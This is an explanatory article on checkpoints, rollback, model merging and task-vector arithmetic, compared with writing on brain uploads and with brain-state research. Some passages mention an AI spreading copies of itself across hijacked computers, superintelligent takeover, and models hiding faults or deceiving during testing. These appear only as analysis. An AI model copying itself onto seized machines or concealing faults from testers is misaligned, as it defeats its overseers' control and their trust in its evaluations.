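# Restoring, copying, merging and doing arithmetic on neural network weights: what whole-model operations achieve without detailed understanding

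## What the operations are and what a checkpoint contains

Whole-model operations treat all the numbers inside a trained neural network as a single object. Anyone who has the file of numbers can restore an earlier version, run copies, average several versions, or add and subtract the changes that training made, without knowing what any one number does. AI developers routinely use these operations to build large language models, the systems that generate text in chatbots and coding assistants. It is still an open question how far these operations can replace understanding the network.

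### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers, which may encode text or an image, into output numbers. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine which function it is. The glossary in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) gives the line y = mx + b as a minimal example, with the slope m and the intercept b as its two weights. Language models have billions of weights. The largest model described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) has about 379 billion, which take up 758 GB at two bytes each.

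*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) points out that people use "model" to mean either these numbers alone or the numbers together with the software that runs them. Whole-model operations change only the numbers, not the software or the architecture (the layout of layers and connections).

Three weights are enough to show how everything else works. Take a network that multiplies its input x by a weight a, multiplies the result by a weight b, and then adds a weight c:

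y = b · (a · x) + c

With the weights W = (2, 3, 1), the toy network computes y = 6x + 1. A single multiplication could compute the same function, but using two makes the effect of changing a depend on the value of b. Weights in real networks also interact in this way.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error. Suppose the training data give 8 as the answer for the input 1. The toy network outputs 7, so its loss is 1 if we use the squared error. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on saving training runs, divides each training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. The forward pass computes the output. The backward pass computes a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. The update moves each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient. In the toy network, the gradients are −6, −4 and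 −2. With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.01, the new weights are (2.06, 3.04, 1.02), the output rises to about 7.28, and the loss falls to about 0.51. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 such steps in its main training stage, each on about 34 million tokens, or fragments of text.

That long first stage, pre-training, yields a base model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data or tasks, and a version fine-tuned for one domain is a specialist. The boundary between pre-training and fine-tuning is partly a matter of labelling. The workshop glossary notes that when there are three training stages in a row, someone has to choose which of them count as pre-training. The label hardly matters for arithmetic on weights, where "base" means the common starting point of the versions involved.

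### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training, often with the extra state needed to resume. The weights are enough to run the model, as Inkawhich (2018) explains in *Saving and Loading Models*, the official guide for the software library PyTorch. Running a network involves only the forward pass, which does not depend on how the weights got their values.

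The update step depends on more than the weights. Most of the extra state belongs to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The optimizer in the example above used only the current gradient, but many also store information about earlier steps. If an optimizer adds nine-tenths of a stored running total to each new gradient, and that total is −10 for the weight a and zero for the others, then a moves by 0.15 instead of 0.06, and the step from (2, 3, 1) leads to (2.15, 3.04, 1.02). Someone who restarted from the weights alone, with the running totals reset to zero, would get (2.06, 3.04, 1.02) from the same training example.

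Adam, the usual optimizer for large models, stores two running averages for every weight: one of the gradient and one of its square. In *DataStates-LLM*, Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026) measured a checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights and found 13 GB of weights and 82 GB of optimizer state, which they say a successful restart needs. Inkawhich's guide puts a resumable checkpoint at two to three times the size of the model. Number formats explain most of the difference. If every number takes four bytes, the weights and two averages together are three times the size of the weights alone. Large runs usually compute with two-byte weights while the optimizer keeps four-byte numbers, often including a more precise copy of the weights. *FastPersist* (2024) counts 12 bytes of optimizer data per weight in that arrangement, which makes the whole checkpoint about seven times the size of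 the weights.

The remaining contents are tiny by comparison and easy to forget. They include the run's position in its learning-rate schedule and in its data, and the state of the random number generators used, for instance, to shuffle documents. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model so that outsiders could replay any step, which required a detailed record of the data position: the number of documents consumed from each source, the number of passes through each source, the exact state of the random generator that picks the next source, and the text left in the buffer at the moment of saving. *CropCop* (2026), a project that trained a plant-disease classifier under session limits on a shared platform, saved a similar list to stop an interrupted session from "silently becoming a different experiment".

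Developers sometimes discard the optimizer state deliberately. Halfway through pre-training its largest model, the K2 Team changed the data mixture, kept only the weights, and raised the learning rate from near zero back to its peak over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second, but because the data also changed, the difference doesn't isolate the effect of discarding the optimizer state. Training continued for another 240,000 steps, so weights alone can start a usable run, although it is a new run rather than a continuation of the old one.

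### How exact a resumed run can be

Resuming from a complete checkpoint still does not guarantee the same weights as an uninterrupted run, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and different hardware combines the pieces in different orders, so the same training step can produce weights that differ in their last digits.

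Donaghy and colleagues removed this source of variation by fixing the order of every sum. Engineering interruptions split their run into seven segments, each restarted from the latest checkpoint. Each restart repeated some steps, so they could compare hashes (short fingerprints of the full state) with those from the earlier segment. Training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimized code.

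Exact repetition is much easier on a single machine with a small network. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, continued training twice from the same checkpoint with the same optimizer state, random seed and data. Both runs had to match bit for bit in their weights, optimizer state and raw outputs. Matching accuracy would have been too weak a test, because two runs that have diverged can round to the same score.

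Resuming most large runs from a checkpoint reproduces the original run only approximately. When the K2 Team resumed training its largest model ten times after a loss spike (a sudden jump in the loss), six attempts got as far as step 199,538. Five of those spiked again, with the new spikes beginning between steps 199,538 and 199,542. The replays took nearly the same course, which is close enough for most engineering purposes but not for auditing a run.

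Keeping the actual checkpoint file is safer than relying on another checkpoint with similar scores, because the other one may respond differently to further training. Truong took 114 checkpoints of a one-layer network learning addition with remainders, and disturbed each by tripling its weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero, for 200 steps. The responses were similar across repeated runs from the same checkpoint but differed between checkpoints. At 500 steps, the reproducibility score was 0.934, where 1 would mean that all the variation lay between checkpoints. In a larger pooled set of runs, the loss and the overall size of the weights did not fully explain the differences. This evidence comes from one small model on one task.

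### The operations in symbols

Let W be the full list of a network's weights. To *restore* a network is to replace W with a saved list, W_s. If the toy network's weights are now (2.06, 3.04, 1.02), restoring the earlier checkpoint returns them to (2, 3, 1). A *rollback* restores an earlier checkpoint, either to continue training from it or to deploy it again.

To *fork* is to start two or more runs or copies from the same checkpoint, so that each begins with the same W_s. Inkawhich warns that PyTorch's command for reading out a model's weights returns a reference to the live numbers, so later training will overwrite a "best" version stored this way unless the user makes a true copy.

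The *average* of k sets of weights is their mean, taken separately for each position in the list:

W_avg = (1/k) · (W_1 + W_2 + … + W_k)

Suppose three late checkpoints of the toy run are (2.1, 2.9, 1.0), (1.9, 3.1, 1.2) and (2.0, 3.0, 0.8). Their mean is (2, 3, 1), because the small variations around a stable value cancel. Taking the mean of checkpoints from one run is called checkpoint averaging. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, began its second training stage from the mean of four checkpoints saved 1,500 steps apart.

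*Merging* combines separately fine-tuned models into one. Song and Zheng (2026) stress in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that this requires no additional training. The simplest method uses the same formula as averaging. Say two people fine-tune the toy base model (2, 3, 1). Specialist A has to learn a slope of 12 and arrives at (2, 6, 1). Specialist B has to learn to output 5 when the input is zero and arrives at (2, 3, 5). Their mean is (2, 4.5, 3), which computes 9x + 3 and so makes half of the change each task requires.

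Subtraction offers a way to keep each change at full strength. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the *task vector* as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights:

t = W_finetuned − W_base

For specialist A this gives t_A = (0, 3, 0), and for specialist B, t_B = (0, 0, 4). You can add a task vector to, or subtract it from, the weights of any model with the same architecture. For the base model, this gives W_base + λt or W_base − λt, where λ sets the strength. Adding both vectors to the toy base with λ = 1 gives (2, 6, 5), which computes 12x + 5 and does both jobs perfectly. Setting λ to one-half gives the plain mean of the two specialists. In general, adding k task vectors to their shared base with λ = 1/k is the same as averaging the k fine-tuned models.

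Subtraction shows why the strength matters. Subtracting all of t_A from the base gives (2, 0, 1), a network that outputs 1 for every input. Subtracting half of it (λ = 0.5) gives (2, 1.5, 1), or 3x + 1. Both networks lie past the base, in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning, so Ilharco and colleagues call the step extrapolation. They choose λ by testing values on held-out data, meaning examples not used in the fine-tuning.

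The toy tasks above combined cleanly because training for each changed different weights. Suppose specialist C learns the same slope of 12 as A, but by changing the first weight, giving (4, 3, 1). Adding the task vectors of A and C gives (4, 6, 1) and a slope of 24, twice what either learned. Averaging them gives (3, 4.5, 1) and a slope of 13.5. This is interference, the damage that changes learned for one task do to another when they are combined. It occurs here even though both specialists had learned the correct slope.

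Averaging can work much worse for networks with no common starting point. The weights (−2, −3, 1) also compute 6x + 1, since the two minus signs cancel, but their mean with the base is (0, 0, 1), which outputs 1 for every input. Real networks have the same problem because reordering the units within a layer, and adjusting their connections to match, leaves the function unchanged. Song and Zheng count (n!)^L equivalent arrangements for a simple network with L hidden layers of n units. Fine-tuning from a shared base mostly avoids this problem, since corresponding units keep corresponding roles.

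### Exact operations, approximate operations, and what "reliable" means

Restoring and copying are exact operations. They reproduce an existing state, so any test results for that state also apply to the restored model or the copy. Resuming training is a separate matter, for the reasons above. Averaging, merging, adding and subtracting are approximate. They create weights that no training run passed through and nobody has tested, so the only way to find out whether the new network works is to run it. There are trivial exceptions, such as adding a task vector to its own base with λ = 1, which returns the fine-tuned model, apart from rounding.

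The K2 Team trained five specialist models from one checkpoint of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged them with a more elaborate formula than the mean. The merge took a few minutes, but training the specialists and evaluating the result took far longer, and both should be included when estimating the time a merge requires.

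Here, an operation is reliable if it succeeds in most attempts and uses a known amount of resources, even if no one knows why it works. An exact operation succeeds if the restored or copied state matches the original. An approximate one succeeds if the new network passes tests its makers chose beforehand, covering both the abilities they wanted to change and those they wanted to keep.

A precise edit, by contrast, changes selected weights to alter one fact or behaviour. It relies on a theory of where the network stores that fact or behaviour, so it can fail if the theory is wrong. Whole-model operations avoid this risk because they don't need such a theory.

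## Two views of how much these operations are worth

Authors argued about the value of copying, restoring and merging minds long before anyone could do these things to a useful language model. Most of the early writing is about uploads (hypothetical software copies of particular human brains, also called emulations), and some is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Two positions from that writing reappear in arguments about today's neural networks. Optimists about whole-model operations hold that a mind stored in a file has large advantages over a brain, even if nobody understands the file. Sceptics hold that the largest advantages will come only when someone can predict what a change to the file will do.

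### What copying offers without understanding

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists things that a digital mind could do and a human could not. The simplest is copying itself. Most people need two or three decades before they can do productive work, and on the figures Sotala used, raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. A copy of a digital mind could start work at once and would cost only the hardware it runs on.

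That makes hardware the limit, and Sotala worked through an example. Folding@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers, reached about 10^15 calculations per second on 290,000 machines. One study put the largest networks of hijacked computers at 350,000 machines. If each machine became a hundred times faster and a mind needed 10^13 calculations per second, a digital mind that took over 350,000 machines could run about 12,000 copies of itself. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation doesn't require an estimate of how well anyone understands the mind.

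Two more of Sotala's advantages go beyond copying. Once one digital mind had mastered a skill, it could pass that skill to all the others. A mind could also improve by trial and error, making thousands or even millions of copies of itself, modifying each differently, testing them over a long period, and deleting those whose modifications turned out harmful or useless. In neural networks, sharing a skill resembles adding a task vector, and the trial-and-error method amounts to forking a model many times and keeping the best fork.

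In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) had already worked out what copying would do to a labour market. He began by explaining how engineers could create an upload without knowing how the brain as a whole produces thought. They would need a good model of small units, such as single brain cells, and a scan showing how the units connect. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new type of computer: "One can port software without understanding it", provided one understands the language in which it was written.

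Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She will agree to be copied if the copy can earn enough to find life worth living, and she may agree even if the copy starts out in debt for its own hardware, as long as its wages will cover the loan. Each copy pushes lawyers' wages down, and the copying continues until wages reach the lowest level that any such upload will accept. At that point a large fraction of all contract lawyers could be copies of one person. Training a worker then has the economics of writing software, with a large initial cost and a small cost for each copy. Years later Hanson told Gizmodo that one good lawyer could be trained and then copied a billion times.

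Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, extended the argument from copying to restoring. People work much less well when they are tired, distracted or bored. If operators saved an upload's state regularly, they could find the moment when it worked best. They could then start a new copy from that snapshot for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. For a longer job, they would let the upload learn the background first, take a new snapshot, and use copies of it for the parts of the job. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. This method requires uploads who accept deletion for the sake of their group, which Shulman calls a superorganism. In Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, most uploads are temporary copies of this kind.

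Shulman expects larger gains from experiments than from rest. Operators could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, and could also alter the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. They would test the copies and use the best performers as the template for the next generation, so improvements would accumulate. Shulman applies the same method to motives. Operators would test copies in staged situations until they had a snapshot whose loyalties they trusted, and would replace every copy after a short period of work, before experience could change its values.

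### Hinton on mortal computation and shared learning

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, makes a related case about networks that already exist. He contrasts two kinds of hardware. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacture, but any of them can run exactly the same model. Engineers could instead build low-power analog machines that learn to exploit the quirks of their own circuits, much as a brain does. The learned connection strengths would be useful only in the machine that learned them. Hinton calls this computation mortal, because the knowledge dies with the hardware.

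A mortal machine's knowledge can still be passed on by training a younger machine to imitate its outputs, but Hinton describes this process as slow and painful. Digital networks don't depend on it. In the abstract of his 2025 talk, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton calls them immortal because they survive the destruction of their hardware as long as someone has stored the connection strengths.

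Identical digital networks can also pool what they learn. Each copy computes a change to its weights from different data, and then all the copies apply the average change. The toy network from the previous section shows why this works. Suppose two copies start at (2, 3, 1), which computes y = 6x + 1. One is given the input 1 with the answer 8. As before, a learning rate of 0.01 gives a change of (0.06, 0.04, 0.02). The other is given the input 0 with the answer 2. Its output is 1, and only the third weight affects the result, so the change is (0, 0, 0.02). Both copies apply the average, (0.03, 0.02, 0.02), and move to (2.03, 3.02, 1.02). A single network trained on both examples at once, with the mean of the two errors as its loss, would have taken the same step.

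The match is exact because both copies had the same weights when they computed their changes. If each copy first trains alone for a thousand steps, the later changes start from different weights, and averaging them is not guaranteed to work well. Hinton's sharing is therefore a way to train one model on many machines, and it provides little evidence about merging specialist models whose weights have diverged.

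In the 2023 abstract, Hinton credits this advantage for chatbots learning thousands of times more than any one person, and in the 2025 abstract he says digital networks are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he explains that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. That figure measures the traffic between machines rather than the useful knowledge it carries, so it is weak support for a precise ratio between networks and people.

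### What the optimists concede

Shulman expects most alterations to an upload to leave it impaired or mentally ill. The method is worthwhile only because operators can delete the failures and reuse the computers. Some discoveries would work only on the individual they were tested on. In a harsh market, competitors might have to adopt changes that raised output but also raised the risk of insanity or altered values. Sotala adds that a modification could cause problems that take a long time to appear, so the copies would need extended testing.

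These authors support merging much less than copying. Hanson's 1994 essay places the merging of distinct copies at the end of the upload era, after people have learned enough about the brain's high-level organisation to modify it substantially. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman, Hanson adds that copies that have adapted to different tasks may have no easy way to combine everything they have learned. Relying on copies of a single version avoids this problem but reduces innovation, and the version that does best on the average task may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also questions whether a large mind's values are separate enough from the rest of it for someone to check or replace them easily.

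Hinton concedes that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take over, people probably couldn't stop it, so he thinks the most urgent research question is how to make sure it never wants to. Immortality and shared learning help a network keep and gain knowledge, but neither gives its makers a way to choose what it wants.

### Sotala's condition

Sotala's survey is also the best starting point for the sceptical view. Sotala ends it by asking how fast hardware improves and how modifiable minds are. The answers determine how much the advantages are worth. The table shows which advantages Sotala ties to each question.

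| Advantage | Depends on better hardware | Depends on minds being easy to understand and modify |
|---|---|---|
| Greater serial speed | Yes | No |
| Copying | Yes | No |
| Greater parallel power | Yes | Yes |
| Better communication | Yes | Yes |
| Overcoming biases | Yes | Yes |
| New mental modules | Yes | Yes |
| Perfect co-operation | No | Yes |
| Transfer of skills | No | Yes |

Copying needs only computers to run the copies, while nearly everything else becomes less effective if minds turn out to be hard to modify. Restoring and forking are forms of copying. Merging, and adding or subtracting task vectors, are attempts to transfer skills or remove traits, so their value depends on how easily minds can be modified.

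Sotala's condition combines two properties, though, and neural networks have only one of them. Their weights are easy to modify but hard to understand. In 2012 it was natural to assume that nobody could usefully change a mind that nobody understood. Whether that is true of neural networks is an empirical question, and the value of arithmetic on weights depends on the answer.

### Reasons to think understanding may be hard to get

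Sotala cites two arguments that bear on how modifiable minds are. Richard Loosemore argued in 2007 that a mind may be a complex system, whose parts depend on one another in such tangled ways that no one can derive the behaviour of the whole from the rules for the parts. The only way to find out what such a system does is to run it. The interaction between the toy network's first two weights is a small example of such dependence.

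If Loosemore is right, a designer can't work back from a desired behaviour to the change that would produce it. Sotala infers that self-improvement would be slower but still possible, through systematic exploration of related designs. Loosemore similarly proposed systematic experiments to find out how local mechanisms relate to overall performance. The argument only partly supports the sceptics. It explains why nobody can reliably predict what a merge will do, but it gives just as much reason to doubt a precise edit, which needs the same kind of prediction. Copying and testing, which take little effort, would be among the few methods left.

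The other argument is about the nature of intelligence. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) asked whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as much of physics does, or are a collection of special tricks. They call this the intelligibility of intelligence. If intelligibility is high, people may be able to design powerful systems that are transparent enough for their makers to demonstrate their safety. If it is low, they expect AI to progress gradually through black-box technologies and to be too complicated for proofs or advance control.

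Salamon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a telephone directory. No simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book will produce the thousands of numbers in the second half. If intelligence were like that, each gain would require new special-purpose tricks, whereas if it rested on general principles, evolution could have raised it by adding more of the same brain tissue. They find some evidence for general principles. Brain size correlates with intelligence within humans, within rats and across species, and complex learning evolved separately in octopus relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. Other evidence is mixed. For example, simple, fully general learning methods exist in theory, but their guarantees assume unlimited computing power.

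Sotala cites Salamon and colleagues for the possible difficulty, but they don't predict it and lean modestly towards intelligence being intelligible. The options they consider also leave out what happened with neural networks, where the training procedure can be written in a few lines but the weights it produces are opaque. Evidence that learning follows simple principles is therefore poor evidence that anyone can understand the resulting weights.

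### Amodei on networks that people grow

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the argument to existing systems in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He explains that a programmer writes the lines a video game character speaks, but nobody writes a language model's behaviour in that way. Its developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the internal mechanisms emerge during training. Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener provides water, sunlight and a trellis but can't decide the exact shape.

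Several practical problems follow from this. Developers can't reliably predict harmful behaviour that they did not intend. They can discover jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, only by trying them. They can't put firm limits on a model's errors, which keeps it out of some high-stakes uses. In fields such as mortgage lending, the law may require an explanation that nobody can give. Testing from the outside is weakest against deception. Amodei compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but isn't reliable.

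Amodei's proposed remedy is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. His long-term goal is a scan that would probably detect a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat what they found, and scan again, as doctors do with an MRI machine. The treatment would mostly be ordinary training. Developers would use their understanding of the model to guide blunt tools and check the results, and wouldn't necessarily need more precise tools.

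Amodei cites some early results. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features, or patterns of internal activity that match recognisable concepts, in the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

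Amodei acknowledges in the essay that a gap remains between abstract theory and practical value. The 30 million features were probably a small fraction of the concepts in the model, since even a small model may hold a billion or more. Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose models within five to ten years, but worried that powerful AI would arrive first. In a footnote closer to the optimists' position, Amodei notes that people understand many systems, such as economies, at the level of principles, and sometimes control them, without understanding them in detail.

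### Choosing among the states that exist

These arguments lead to the sceptics' main objection, that an operator who can't predict what a change to the weights will do can only choose among states that training happened to produce, or mix them. The objection extends the reasoning in Amodei's essay to rollback and merging, which the essay doesn't discuss.

The toy network makes the limit visible. Suppose its owner has the base model (2, 3, 1) and specialist A, which is (2, 6, 1). Adding the task vector at strength λ gives

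W_base + λt_A = (2, 3 + 3λ, 1)

which computes y = (6 + 6λ)x + 1. By varying λ the owner can get any slope at all, but the output for the input 0 stays at 1. If the owner wants it to be 5, no value of λ will help. Someone who understood the network would know that the third weight sets that output, and would simply change it to 5. The same limit applies at full scale. With one strength for each of five specialists, the owner of a model with 379 billion weights has five numbers to adjust.

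The optimists can fairly reply that the owner can show the base model examples in which the input 0 goes with the answer 5, and training will change the third weight even if nobody knows what that weight does. Specialist B in the previous section was made this way. Choosing the data gives the owner considerable control over which states training produces, and Shulman's repeated rounds of variation and selection could take a model far from where it started. So the objection is too strong for any ability that examples can demonstrate and a test can measure. It has more force for faults that nobody has noticed, or that a model might hide during testing, because the owner can neither write the examples nor tell which copy is free of the fault.

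### Which claims are about real networks

Hanson and Shulman wrote only about uploads, which still don't exist. Sotala covered uploads and AGI, both hypothetical in 2012. Loosemore, like Salamon and colleagues, wrote about AI that researchers had not yet designed. Hinton and Amodei describe existing networks, except in their predictions about superhuman systems.

Like uploads, networks can easily be copied and restored, and one of Shulman's proposals is now routine. Using a language model normally leaves its weights unchanged, so every new conversation starts from the same snapshot unless the developer has added some form of memory. The severalfold gain doesn't apply to networks, because it came from replacing tired workers with rested ones and fixed weights don't get tired.

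Shulman's experiments apply less directly to neural networks. Most random changes to a brain would do harm, but each step of training follows the gradient, so a modified network is much more likely to work than a modified upload. Testing a network may be harder, though. Shulman's testers would use what people know about human psychology to judge an upload's loyalty, and would also observe its software directly. Amodei complains that developers of language models can't yet interpret what they see inside their models.

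Hanson's doubts about merging concerned brains. They may not fully apply to specialist models fine-tuned from the same base model, because the weights of those models still correspond to one another.

### The questions in dispute

The two views lead to different expectations on six points, all of which evidence can address.

- Do brains have any equivalent of these operations? Hinton's argument depends on the contrast with a brain, whose knowledge dies with it and passes to others only through teaching. The more that biology or culture can do the same work, the smaller the advantage of having a file.
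- Does a rollback remove a fault? Shulman's snapshots protect against changes that happen after the save. If the fault was already present, or if the same training would bring it back, restoring the old weights gains little.
- Can testing copies replace understanding? Sotala and Shulman would keep the copies that perform best over long and varied tests. Amodei doubts that outside tests can detect deception, and if so, selection could keep a copy that merely hides its faults well.
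- How far does merging reach? Averaging works by design for identical copies that share every step of training. Hanson expected trouble with copies that had adapted to different tasks, and merged specialists are exactly that.
- Does subtraction remove a trait cleanly? It can do so only if the weight changes behind the trait are largely separate from those behind everything else. Sotala limits the transfer of skills to those that are modular, and Hanson questions whether values are.
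- Do precise edits do better? The sceptics need them to, or at least need understanding to improve the choice of blunter methods. If edits based on a theory of the network fail as often as arithmetic on whole models, a lack of understanding costs little for now. Loosemore's argument gives a reason to expect trouble with both.

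## Whether brains have any equivalent

Restoring a brain would mean reading out its state and later writing it back. Neuroscientists can read part of this state from the dead tissue of small animals, but nobody can write it back. The closest medical procedures pause a brain or disrupt some of its memories. Biologists do restore bacteria to earlier states, but this recovers a genome rather than anything learned.

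### Reading and writing a brain

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses through which they pass signals to one another. Researchers completed the first one, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, in 1986. Fruit flies are now the most complex animals with a complete connectome, according to *A Complex Network-Based Approach for Detecting and Characterizing Power Neurons in Drosophila*. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* maps the brain and nerve cord of a female fly, with about 160,000 neurons and on the order of 10^8 synaptic connections. Earlier complete connectomes, of worms and sea squirts, had 10^3 to 10^4 synapses. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the same parts of a male fly, which has 166,700 neurons according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for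 neuroscience*.

Making such a map destroys the brain and produces a very large amount of data. The team that mapped the female's brain and nerve cord cut the tissue into 7,010 slices and photographed each one with an electron microscope. Software then traced every cell through the stack, and people corrected its mistakes. An earlier map of a female fly's brain took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* gives their total size as about 106 terabytes, roughly 140 times the size of the largest K2-Horizon model's weights. The raw images take up about a megabyte per synapse, compared with two bytes per weight.

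Maps of the mouse brain are either partial or coarse. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a synapse-level map of about one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, around one five-hundredth of the whole brain. *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* (Liu, 2026) describes a newer map of the motor cortex that combines 547 experiments tracing where signals go. It divides the area into 16 subregions by where they send signals, but it doesn't record individual synapses.

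Even a complete connectome lacks much of what a checkpoint contains. It shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but the strength of a synapse also depends on its chemistry, which electron microscope images mostly don't reveal. For the toy network y = b · (a · x) + c, a connectome would show the order of the operations but give only a rough idea of the values 2, 3 and 1. A connectome also leaves out the hormones and other signalling chemicals that can make the same circuit behave differently. The synapse counts are uncertain too, because the software that detected synapses in the fly images was highly accurate only when researchers ignored pairs of neurons joined by fewer than five synapses. The stronger connections tend to recur from fly to fly, so this filter may discard some of what makes an individual brain different.

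Writing synapse strengths into a brain is even harder than reading them. No instrument can set more than a tiny fraction of the synapse strengths in a living brain, and a human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses. Even a perfect scan could only be run as a simulation, like the uploads Hanson and Shulman imagined.

### Stopping a brain and starting it again

A connectome also omits the brain's electrical activity at the moment of death. This omission may matter less, because a network's checkpoint doesn't save its momentary activity either, and brains can recover after their normal activity stops.

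General anaesthesia is the everyday example. *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans* (Mashour, Palanca and colleagues, 2021) compared 30 healthy volunteers who were deeply anaesthetised for three hours with 30 who stayed awake. Both groups then took six mental tests every half hour. The anaesthetised volunteers were impaired on all six when they regained consciousness. Three hours later, their accuracy was close to the awake group's, but they were still slower on four tests. Abstract reasoning recovered unexpectedly early.

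Anaesthesia is more like pausing a program than reloading a file, because people wake with the memories they had when they went under, including unwanted ones. The study also needed the awake group because taking a test changes the brain and people improve with practice, so a return to the original score would not have proved full recovery. Networks don't have this problem, because testing them leaves their weights unchanged.

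Vitrification replaces much of the water in tissue with protective chemicals, so that rapid cooling turns the tissue into a glassy solid without forming ice crystals. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) cooled slices of mouse brain 0.35 mm thick to −196 °C, stored them for up to a week, and rewarmed them. Their main test was long-term potentiation, in which a burst of stimulation strengthens a synapse for an hour or more. Many neuroscientists regard it as a basis of learning. At one well-studied synapse, responses rose to 138% of their starting level in vitrified slices and 158% in fresh ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with seven slices in one group and eight in the other, the comparison could easily have missed a real loss. The vitrified slices also used about a quarter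 less oxygen than fresh tissue. Exposure to the chemicals without deep cooling caused nearly the same drop, so the chemicals were probably responsible for most of it.

Recovery was less reliable with whole brains. German and colleagues pumped the chemicals through the blood vessels of dead mice, vitrified the brains inside the skulls, then cut slices for testing. Only one attempt in three produced usable tissue. Long-term potentiation in that tissue matched the controls, but the team had excluded brains that showed no electrical activity, so the result applies to the best cases. Such slices deteriorate after 10 to 15 hours, which limits what researchers can learn about lasting recovery. In Science Focus' *We’re closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*, German calls the study a proof of principle.

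These experiments show that synapses can still change as they do in learning after vitrification, but they didn't test whether anything the mouse had already learned survived. Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco tested that in *C. elegans* in 2015. They exposed young worms to a smell, vitrified and revived them, and found that as adults the worms still responded to it as trained worms do.

Even if vitrification eventually worked on a whole human brain, it would provide a pause rather than a checkpoint, because the stored brain is the original. The brain can't be used while it is stored, and reviving it leaves no stored copy to return to.

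### Disrupting memories and removing tissue

Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which treats severe depression by inducing a seizure under anaesthesia, can look like a rollback because patients often lose memories from before the treatment. Jelovac, Landau and colleagues (2025), in *Retrograde amnesia following electroconvulsive therapy for depression*, asked patients the same questions about their lives before and after treatment, and compared their answers with those of depressed inpatients who had never had ECT. The comparison group's answers became 24–25% less consistent. ECT added a further 7 to 10 percentage points to this loss of consistency with electrodes on the right side of the head, and 18 to 21 points with electrodes on both temples. The extra loss was just as large three months later. Patients were not randomly assigned to ECT, so the researchers adjusted for differences such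 as age and severity of depression.

*Autobiographical memory after electroconvulsive therapy* (Mathiassen, Semkovska and colleagues, 2026) combined nine studies with 432 patients and 173 controls and also found a larger loss after ECT. In the four studies that followed patients for six months or more, the lost memories didn't seem to return. The published studies probably overstate the effect somewhat, because the pattern of results suggests that studies finding small differences were less likely to be published.

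The loss mainly affects memories of fairly recent events, but it doesn't restore the patient's brain to an earlier state. It is patchy, and the doctor can't choose which memories are lost. Doctors also don't want to restore the earlier state, because the treatment is meant to relieve the patient's depression.

Some researchers have tried to choose which memory to disrupt. Their method relies on reconsolidation, in which a recalled memory becomes unstable until the brain stores it again. In an experiment described in BioEd Online's *zapping brain can help spot clean nasty memories*, Marijn Kroes and colleagues showed two disturbing slide-show stories to 42 patients who were due to have ECT. They later reminded each patient of one story just before a session. A day after treatment, patients scored close to chance on questions about that story.

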